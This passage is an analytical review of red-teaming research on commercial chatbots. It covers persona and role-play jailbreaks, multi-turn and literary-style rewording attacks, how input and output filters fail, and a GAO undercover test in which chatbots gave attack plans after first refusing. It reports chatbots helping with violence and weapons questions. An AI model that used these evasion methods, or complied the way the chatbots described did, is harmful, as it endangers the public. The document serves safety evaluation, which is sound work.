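A persona can also make a model safer. Li, Yang and colleagues cite work in which expert personas improved a model's alignment but made it less accurate. In their own experiment, however, the calm and responsible persona made three of the four models much less safe, so developers who give a chatbot a careful role still need to measure how safe its answers are.

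### What filters would change

These experiments mostly measure *a* and leave out the filters. If the persona had no effect on *r*, the filter's recall on answered requests, the residual rate, *a* × (1 − *r*), would rise in proportion to *a*. With an *r* of 90%, the average personality on Llama would raise the residual rate from 0.33% to 1.73%.

But a persona may well change *r*, and could even increase it. If the business puts the persona in the system prompt, an input filter that reads only the user's message will return the same verdict with or without it. In Karne's test, WildGuard missed 27% of the directly worded requests that Gemma answered, but only 11% of those it refused. If a persona made the model answer 20 requests, a random sample of those it would otherwise refuse, WildGuard would miss about two of them. The persona would therefore add 20 harmful answers without the filter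 and two with it.

That calculation favours the filter, because a persona may mainly affect requests that the model was already close to answering, and filters tend to miss those too. A user who writes the persona into the message also changes the text an input filter receives, and an output filter might misclassify a harmful answer in a character's voice as fiction. Measuring *r* under persona framing would require running a filter on the requests that models answer in character.

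Li, Wen and colleagues come closest to such a measurement. As an alternative to their training, they tried a check in which a language model evaluates the exchange for harm, similar to a guard model used as a filter. With this check, the rate of harmful answers from the original Qwen model under the selected personas fell from 60.1% to 21.7%:

21.7% = 60.1% × (1 − *r*), so *r* ≈ 64%

The check stopped almost two-thirds of the harmful answers, but harmful answers were still four times as common as after the persona training. The check is simple, and the result can't be applied to the filters that companies build for weapons or cybersecurity.

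*Persona Non Grata* used Llama Guard 3 to grade every answer as harmful or not, so its data can't provide a similar estimate for Llama Guard 3 as an output filter. At the same threshold, the filter would have blocked every answer graded harmful, and the measured residual rate would have been zero by definition. A useful test needs a different model for the grader than for the filter.

Very few studies measure persona framing through a full commercial system, with its own model, filters and settings. None of the four compared here reports how often harmful output still gets through such a system. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reached Gemini through Google's service, but they did not separate the model's refusals from any blocks by Google's filters. Anthropic's public contest included both role-play and filters, but its results don't give a separate success rate for role-play.

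Researchers can also test complete systems on platforms that sell conversations with AI characters, and Wei, Zhang and Tyson published a benchmark of such platforms in 2025. Comparing a character platform with an ordinary chatbot can't isolate the effect of the persona, because the two may also differ in their underlying model, training and filters. A tester would need to send the same requests to the same platform with and without the character.

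Some assistants remember facts about their users. This stored profile is closer to a user's claim about their identity than to a persona, but it may still change what the model will say, and a test in a fresh account would not detect the change.

The table lists the comparisons with a baseline. The figures from Zhao, Hu and colleagues show the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, so they may include some harmless answers. The other percentages include only answers that a grader judged harmful.

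| Study | Model | Type of persona | Without persona | With persona | Filter on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 24 personalities, system prompt | 3.3% | 17.3% | No |
| | Gemma 3 27B | Same | 10.7% | 31.6% | No |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | Same | 2.8% | 25.2% | No |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | Same | 4.3% | 28.9% | No |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 24 personalities, activations | 3.3% | 61.8% | No |
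| | Gemma 3 27B | Same | 10.7% | 10.8% | No |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | Same | 2.8% | 9.4% | No |
| | Qwen3.5 27B | Same | 4.3% | 3.5% | No |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Six open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Eight fictional characters, system prompt | Baseline | Fewer refusals at first, then close to baseline | Not stated for Gemini |
| Zhao, Hu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Ten characters, fine-tuning | 4.9% | 27.0% | No |
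| | Qwen2.5 7B | Same | 5.7% | 18.7% | No |
| | Gemma 2 9B | Same | 1.9% | 8.6% | No |
| Li, Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Personas selected for harmful answers | 6.7% | 60.1% | No |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | Same | Not reported | 21.7% | Yes, a check by a language model |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 4.6% | 30.2% | No |

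## Benchmarks run through companies' own services

Most persona experiments run a model without filters, so they can't show what would reach a user. In 2026, several groups published tests that went through the companies' own services. The testers send requests to an endpoint, an address where a developer's program can reach a model and get its reply. Any filters the company runs there act on the request and the answer, so a harmful answer that comes back has got past every layer that acts during the conversation. The share of such answers is a residual rate for that service and those requests.

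### Differences between an endpoint and an app

A company's endpoint and its consumer app can give different answers even when they use the same model. The app adds the company's system prompt and sometimes stored facts about the user, while a developer using the endpoint writes a different system prompt or none. Anthropic corrected Fable 5's weaknesses on suicide and self-harm in its app's system prompt, so a benchmark run through the endpoint would have missed the improvement. Blocked requests can also produce different results, because a tester may receive only a stop code at the endpoint when a fallback model would have answered the user in the Claude app.

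Filters can change a benchmark result even when the model stays the same. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives results from AILuminate, a safety test run by an industry group. It grades two models from the French company Mistral "Fair" when used through the API, the interface for developers, and "Good" with an added output filter. The models date from 2024 and a grade is less precise than a rate, but few published comparisons change only the filter.

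Many companies host open models, and each sets up its service differently, so a safety result from one host may not apply to another. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested 103 endpoints serving six open models against copies it ran itself. Accuracy was significantly lower on 24 of the endpoints. Hosts compress the weights, limit the length of answers and sometimes introduce bugs. The index covers tool use, scientific reasoning and long documents, so it doesn't show that any of this weakens refusals.

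### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The same company launched a safety index in December 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), it combines five evaluations. Four adapt public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse when attacked with common methods.

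The index focuses on harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, self-harm and child abuse. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and privacy, where it depends on context. This should avoid much of the problem Chouldechova and colleagues found in older test sets, which counted some acceptable requests as harmful.

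Each harmful request needs a harmless comparison, or a model that refused everything would come first. Scale AI's *Fortress*, which describes the test behind FORTRESS-AA, pairs more than 1,000 expert-written attacks with harmless requests. Artificial Analysis likewise measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. It averages the two, with more weight on refusals. Suppose that refusals counted for two-thirds of a simple weighted average:

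score = ⅔ × harmful requests refused + ⅓ × harmless requests answered

A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 80% of the harmless ones would score 86.7%. So would a model that refuses 80% and answers 100%, although it lets through twice as many harmful requests. Estimating the residual rate therefore requires the refusal rate itself, which Artificial Analysis also charts. The share of harmful requests not refused is only an upper limit on the share that get harmful replies, because a reply that isn't a refusal may contain nothing harmful.

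Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints but runs open models on its own machines without filters. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker would face, since someone who downloads an open model can leave the filters off. This is a reasonable way to measure risk, but a gap between a proprietary model and an open one may come from the filters rather than from better refusal training. Filters accounted for nearly all the difference on the prompts from Anthropic's first bounty programme.

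A score for a whole service also can't show which layer declined a request. Jordan's August 2026 test separates the layers for one model, Claude Opus 5. Of the harmful HarmBench prompts that were declined, Anthropic's filter blocked 37%. The filter and the model together let through 5.7% of the harmful prompts, so at most 5.7% got a harmful answer. These figures don't show how many of the blocked prompts Opus 5 would have refused anyway.

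The index uses a list of risks that Nvidia and Microsoft developed with other companies, many of which make models or sell AI security. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia released tools at the same time that combine shared definitions of risk with tests and further training. Developers can now use the index's definitions to train models, which may make the models safer or only raise their scores.

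### Searching for attacks that work across a subject

A refusal rate on fixed requests gives little idea of how much work an attacker would need to do. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, tried to measure this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that it tested four leading models under identical conditions. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, all built from publicly documented methods. The subjects were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

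| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The differences are far too large to be chance. Anthropic and OpenAI also run their strongest filters on these subjects, so the result is consistent with the filters working. But the tests don't separate the effect of the filters from that of the models' own refusals.

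Some attacks may still work on a model even when the test finds no universal ones. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests in a subject would produce many harmful answers but would not count as universal. The search could also have missed rare universal attacks. If 0.3% of the attacks that the random method can assemble were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum that a model can meet without being secure.

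### Cisco's tests with one message and with many

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over a conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single messages with conversations on 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 conversational attacks (6,986 in total), in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

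| Model | Success with one message | Success over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Lowest of the 15 models | 2.19% | 7.89% |
| Highest of the 15 models | 64.91% | 88.30% |

Attacks using a single message succeeded almost equally often against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, but attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. For eight of the 15 models, the single-message and conversation success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

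The extra messages can't explain all of this. An attacker who is allowed several messages can always stop after one, so the success rate on the same requests should not fall. Yet it fell for all three Amazon models, by 34.74 points for Nova Lite. So the two tests must also differ in something else, such as the requests, the style of attack or what counts as a success. The same differences may have inflated the increases for other models.

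Conley and Chang tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its written reasoning on and off. Turning it on lowered the success rate of attacks in conversations by 44.83 points, with the rest of the evaluation unchanged. Reasoning models did no better than others in the persona experiments by Li, Yang and colleagues, but those experiments compared different models rather than one model in two settings. A business that turns off reasoning to save time or money may therefore be making its chatbot less safe without knowing it.

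Role-play was one of the conversational strategies tested. Average success rates across models differed little between strategies, so role-play does not stand out as especially effective in these conversations. The choice of model mattered much more. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models were between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points apart. Role-play attacks therefore succeeded at least 79.5% of the time against one model and at most 20.5% of the time against another. These results compare role-play with other attacks, so they do not measure the effect of a persona, unlike the experiments on open models.

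Successful single-message attacks were concentrated in a few types, including impersonation and softened wording. The success of softened wording fits Karne's finding that models answer more requests when the wording is less blunt. Defences were weakest on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, most of which are far less dangerous than a weapon recipe and lie outside the companies' strictest filters.

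Conley and Chang say that their results describe the underlying models, not finished products with system prompts and content filters. But the models are closed, so outsiders normally reach them through an API that still applies the company's built-in filters. The figures probably reflect the models plus some filtering of unknown strength. This makes them hard to use either as *a*, the rate at which the model alone gives harmful answers, or as the residual rate of a product.

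Press coverage made these limits less clear. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline gives success rates of up to 88%. The highest rate in *Proprietary Problems* is also 88%, but that rate is for one model across all subjects. If the headline's figure comes from there, it isn't a success rate for questions about biological weapons and doesn't apply to all three chatbots.

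### Harmful requests in literary styles

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) started with the harmful requests from the AILuminate test. They had a language model rewrite the requests in five literary or scholarly styles without changing their aim. They then sent the originals and the rewritten versions, each as a single message, to 31 models through public APIs.

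The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55% of the time. Success rates for the rewritten requests ranged from 36.83% for the least effective style to 64.68% for the most effective. Rewritten requests about weapons of mass destruction succeeded slightly more often than average, at 57.47%, although companies have the most reason to guard against those.

Results varied widely by developer. Anthropic's models gave harmful answers to 16.73% of the rewritten requests, about 14 percentage points more than for the originals. OpenAI's did so for around 42%, and several other developers' for more than 65%. Models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had the largest increase, 72.5 points. The overall average therefore depends on which developers are in the sample and is a poor guide to any particular service.

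None of these requests asked the model to play a character, so harmful answers can increase greatly without a persona. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly found that the scenario and instructions in their role-play wrappers mattered more than the persona.

Karne found that indirect wording weakened both trained refusals and filters, which is one possible explanation for the increase. The benchmark extends that pattern from open models to commercial services, but it can't show how much of the increase came from models failing to refuse and how much from filters failing to block. The services may have had no strong filter for subjects such as defamation and election advice, which had some of the highest rates.

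The grading could also be wrong in some cases. Three open models voted on each answer, and people decided the unclear cases. One of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, had also rewritten the requests. The graders looked for instructions or technical details that would enable harm, which is stricter than counting every reply that isn't a refusal. But answers to requests to interpret a strange text are likely to be long and speculative, and a grader may mark content in them as harmful even if a person could not use it.

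### Inferring which defence failed

Some researchers have tried to find weaknesses in a company's safeguards from the replies alone. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, divide safeguards into four checkpoints, based on whether they check the input or the output and whether they respond to particular words or to the user's intent. They chose 13 methods of evasion, assigned each to the checkpoint it was meant to defeat, and ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

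Dhahbi and Thimmaraju found that 22.6% of the attacks worked when each was counted as either a success or a failure. Their weighted success rate, which gives partial credit for partial leaks, was 52.7% overall, 13% for methods aimed at word checks on the input, and 72% to 79% for methods aimed at the output. They concluded that output defences are the weakest.

That conclusion requires more than the replies can show. For an attack to succeed, the request has to pass the input filter, the model has to answer it, and the answer has to pass the output filter:

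success rate = *i* × *m* × *o*

Here *i* is the share of requests that the input filter lets through, *m* the share of those that the model answers harmfully, and *o* the share of those answers that the output filter lets through. Suppose a method succeeds 13% of the time. The input filter may have stopped the other 87% of requests, or the model may have refused them all. A tester who sees only the final reply can't tell which happened.

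High success rates are easier to interpret, but they don't show a weakness specific to the output filter, even if the researchers designed the method to defeat it. If a method works 75% of the time, then *i*, *m* and *o* must each be at least 0.75, so all three layers let most of these attacks through. There may not even be an output filter. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju took their requests from public, general-purpose test sets, while the companies' strongest output filters cover a narrow range of subjects.

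Trained refusal also fits poorly into a scheme of input and output checks, because the model processes the whole request before generating a response. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju present the sequence of checkpoints as a hypothesis and acknowledge that the companies' defences are proprietary. Their results support ranking the evasion methods by how well each worked on these three services, but not ranking the layers of defence.

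Additional information can help identify which layer blocked a request. Jordan used stop codes to identify filter blocks at Anthropic's endpoint. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju cite 2024 work by Deng and colleagues, who inferred from the timing of replies that several chatbots checked answers as they wrote them. The best evidence comes from switching one layer off while leaving the others on, which usually only the company can do.

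If a full success counts as 1, the replies that the ordinary count treats as failures must have averaged about 0.39 to bring the weighted rate to 52.7%, so the graders saw partial leaks in a large share of them. But if graders gave partial credit for the safe partial answers that OpenAI trains GPT-5 to give, the weighted rate would penalise the model for doing what its developer intended.

### Repeated attempts, later changes and usable answers

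Testers usually report the chance of success per attempt, but attackers can try repeatedly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 44% of the time on Gemini and 13% on Astra.

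Account review may stop an attacker before the tenth attempt. A success rate per attempt doesn't account for this, so it may overstate what a persistent attacker can get from one account. Account review would hinder an attacker less if they had several accounts or moved to a less protected service after a refusal.

Benchmark results also go out of date when companies change their safeguards. A company can patch a weakness that a test has exposed, as Anthropic did when it retrained a Fable 5 classifier after an outside report. Companies can also relax their filters, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards a month after FAR.AI published its results for the model in July 2026. Only a new test could show whether Fable 5 still resists the same attacks.

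Most of these tests measure whether an answer looks harmful, not whether it would work. Anthropic found that disguised attacks tend to produce less accurate answers, and a benchmark would count a wrong recipe as a success if the grader couldn't recognise the mistake. Experts can catch such mistakes or confirm that an answer is accurate. Constantin reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in 2025, and that biology experts judged some of its responses "dangerously accurate".

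## Undercover tests by investigators posing as users

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from four chatbots and had experts check the results. Its investigators posed as ordinary users with paid accounts, without the companies' knowledge, so they faced every safeguard a customer would, including the account review that benchmarks run through an endpoint mostly leave out.

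### GAO's test of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on 18 November, covers two scenarios that GAO chose with experts. In one, the attacker wants to kill or injure many people with an explosive device, and in the other, to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. GAO randomly assigned two of the four most-used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to each scenario. It calls them A to D in its results, so readers can't tell which chatbot did what, and it withholds its prompts.

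In less than 12 hours of testing, GAO got every chatbot to produce information that could help someone carry out an attack. It checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO called the plans "largely viable" despite mistakes such as inaccurate maps. GAO did not test every instruction, and it judged whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. Its checks were still stricter than those in most benchmarks.

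All four chatbots refused at first, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. In its own summary, GAO says only that the prompts triggered safeguards in each case, and it groups refusals, removed text and suspended accounts together. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* adds that both chatbots in the explosives scenario refused before they gave the information, and that one in the grid scenario refused part of a request and later answered it. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have missed these answers.

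GAO used role-play as one of its methods, according to Homeland Security News Wire. GAO gives no separate result for role-play, so the test provides no figure to add to those from the persona experiments. "Role-play" could also cover both giving the model a character and inventing an identity for the user.

The strongest filters that Anthropic and OpenAI describe cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Questions about a conventional explosive or a physical attack on the grid may get lighter checks. If so, GAO's success is weak evidence about the strongest filters.

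### Safeguards that act after the answer

Trained refusals and most filters act before the user receives the harmful text, or while the model is still writing it. GAO also saw apparent safeguards act later. Scripps News reports that both chatbots in the grid scenario removed some information they had already given. According to IBTimes UK, one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended.

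GAO could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors, probably because the two look the same to a user. A filter that rereads stored conversations and a fault in the storage software can both leave a gap in the chat history, and only the company's records would show the cause. GAO's summary nevertheless lists removal of information among the safeguards its prompts triggered, so GAO may have counted a software fault as a working safeguard.

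Even deliberately removing an answer comes too late to keep the information from the user, who may have already read or copied it. Removal can make the text harder to find again and may stop the model from building on it later in the conversation. But the answer should still count as harmful in the residual rate, because it reached the user. A tester who checked only the saved chat history would miss it.

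A suspension can prevent a plan only if

time from first suspicious message to suspension < time the user needs to finish

GAO's investigators spent under 12 hours working on each chatbot, though they may have spread those hours over several days. One company suspended them, but its review was too slow, and GAO reports no suspensions by the other three. GAO does not name the companies, so the results can't be compared with what each company says about its account reviews.

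Even a late suspension blocks the user's next request. Planning an attack takes less time than carrying it out, so a company that notices within days could alert the police before anyone is hurt. Hassan has called for companies to report illegal activity to law enforcement. A user who is only suspended still has the plan and can open an account elsewhere.

Faster suspensions would leave less time to check for mistakes, and a mistaken suspension does more harm than a filter wrongly blocking one answer. In December 2026 OpenAI restored the account of Real America's Voice, a conservative television network, after deactivating it for alleged election interference. *So It Begins* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState, reports that OpenAI apologised and called the deactivation a mistake. The network said that it had received no warning and never learned what caused the deactivation.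 Its staff lost access to ChatGPT, which they had used for research, graphics and coding.

Companies can also watch some accounts more closely than others. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that its moderation varies and that the paid US accounts in the test pose less risk than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO may therefore have tested Grok where its checks were lighter, which limits what the result shows about other accounts. An attacker in the United States can also pay for a subscription, though, so this doesn't make the test unrealistic.

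### How much four successes can show

Anthropic objected that the tests covered a single point in time, had too few trials to be statistically significant and could not support comparisons between chatbots. GAO agreed on all three points, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. More trials would not have made a ranking meaningful, because the chatbots faced different scenarios.

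Four successes in four tests do set a rough lower limit, however. Let *q* be the chance that a team like GAO's gets a usable plan from one chatbot in a test of this length. If *q* is the same for all four and the tests are independent, then

probability of four successes = *q*⁴

With *q* = 0.47, this is about 5%. A value much below one half would therefore make GAO's result surprising. If the chatbots differ, the same limit applies to their average *q*. The evidence about any single chatbot is much weaker, because a single test would succeed one time in twenty even if *q* were only 5%.

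This *q* describes hours of persistent effort by people who know common ways around safeguards. The share of all harmful requests that get harmful answers can be far lower. According to FedScoop, Kevin Walsh, who co-wrote the report, said one company gave GAO a breakdown of the replies to more than 300 of GAO's prompts. By the company's count, about a third were harmless answers, a third were refusals, and a third redirected the investigators towards something less harmful. Walsh said GAO got the information it wanted anyway.

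OpenAI's own count shows how both descriptions can be right. It reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the rate was 0.9%. With an independent chance of 0.9% each time, 325 requests would produce at least one such answer with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.009)³²⁵ ≈ 95%

GAO's requests were not independent, because the investigators could learn from each reply, and many of the requests may have been harmless. But the calculation shows that a safeguard can work over 99% of the time and still fail against almost anyone who keeps trying for long enough. Account review is meant to stop such users, but it acted too late in GAO's tests.

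The figure of three reflects OpenAI's own judgment of which answers broke its policies. GAO instead judged the finished plan, which its investigators put together from the chatbot's replies, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. GAO replied that its description of its methods gives more detail on this, and that ChatGPT did in the end provide information that could be used in an attack.

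The objection is reasonable, since some of the information in a plan is public and breaks no rule on its own. A grader who scores one answer at a time would not count it as harmful, while an expert who reads the whole plan might consider it essential. But OpenAI's policy, as described in its letter to GAO, is that models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable elsewhere. Under that policy, ChatGPT's harmless-looking answers also count as failures if it had enough context to recognise the aim. Readers can't settle this for particular answers, because GAO has good reason not to publish the conversations.

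The test also can't show which layer failed, or whether a filter covered the subject at all. GAO counts denials without separating refusals by the model from blocks by a filter. Scripps News reports that Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results. If a company had the conversations, it could rerun them with one layer switched off at a time.

### The missing comparison with web search

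Anthropic also objected that GAO had no measure of uplift, meaning how much a chatbot adds to what a user could do without it:

uplift = success with the chatbot − success with ordinary web search

Investigators could measure any speed advantage from using a chatbot by giving the same task to two groups of people with similar skills and letting only one group use a chatbot. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any such advantage was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK.

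The investigators took twelve hours with the chatbots, but nobody knows how long they would have needed with a search engine. This weakens any claim about how much danger the chatbots add. The test also doesn't show who would benefit most, since GAO's staff could draw on their own experience, while a less capable attacker might gain more from the chatbot or be less able to get past its refusals. Homeland Security News Wire describes the chatbot as a first barrier and says that how much its weakness matters depends on the defences behind it.

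However, the safeguards failed regardless of how much uplift the chatbots provided. All four companies try to stop their chatbots from helping with attacks, and all four chatbots helped. Low uplift would make those failures less harmful.

### Newer models and OpenAI's replay

The tests took place months before the report came out. Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. According to Scripps News, SpaceXAI said it had improved every layer of its technology, including safety training and moderation, and had configured its model to refuse requests with criminal intent, even hidden intent. In a statement to ABC News, quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, an OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point and also mentioned monitoring,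 human review and enforcement.

Only OpenAI offered a test in support. It sent the requests behind the 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Astra also refused the prompts that produced the three responses OpenAI considered failures, according to FedScoop. GAO did not verify these results.

The replay is useful evidence that the newer model handles these particular requests better, but much weaker evidence that GAO would fail if it tried again. The investigators had shaped their requests around the older model's replies, and they would have adapted to Astra's replies too. The same problem with replayed attacks appeared in the experiments on stacked safeguards. A fair repeat would give new investigators the same scenarios, the same number of hours and ordinary accounts.

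Newer models are not always harder to misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* came out on 17 November 2026, the day before GAO's report. In it, the company says that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of its two new models after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Testers posing as thirteen-year-olds

An earlier undercover test covered more products and used a fixed set of prompts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published results for ten chatbots in March 2026. The testers had posed as thirteen-year-olds in Ireland and the United States in November and December 2025. They used nine scenarios involving violence, with two prompts each, and collected 720 responses, according to the training company AI CERTs. That is an average of four responses per prompt from each chatbot.

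Perplexity and Meta AI helped with planning in nearly every exchange, while Claude refused 68% of requests and discouraged violence in most of its refusals. If each chatbot gave 72 responses, chance alone would put Claude's refusal rate between about 57% and 79%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the responses came from only 18 prompts and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Still, such a wide gap between Claude and the two most compliant chatbots is very unlikely to be due to chance.

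The 32% of requests that Claude did not refuse may include some that got harmless replies. The discouragement is a small clue that the model, rather than a filter, probably made most of these refusals, since a filter's notice does not usually try to talk a user out of violence.

These testers gave the user a false identity and did not ask the model to play a character, so the results don't show how persona framing affects answers. Unlike a claim to be a toxicologist, an age of thirteen gives the model a reason to be more careful, particularly about violence. A chatbot that helps a supposed child plan an attack has therefore failed in an easier case than one that helps a supposed professional. To measure how much the age changed the answers, the testers would have needed to send the same prompts from adult accounts.

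Character.AI, one of the ten products, offers conversations with invented characters. AI CERTs reports that it sometimes encouraged users. Comparing it with nine other companies' products can't show whether the characters contributed to this.

Every chatbot received the same kind of prompts, so this test allows rough comparisons between them, which GAO's does not. It shows how chatbots respond to a prepared question, but less about how they respond when a user persists after a refusal. Claude did far better than the most compliant products in this test, but a few months later GAO's investigators got usable attack information from Claude too.
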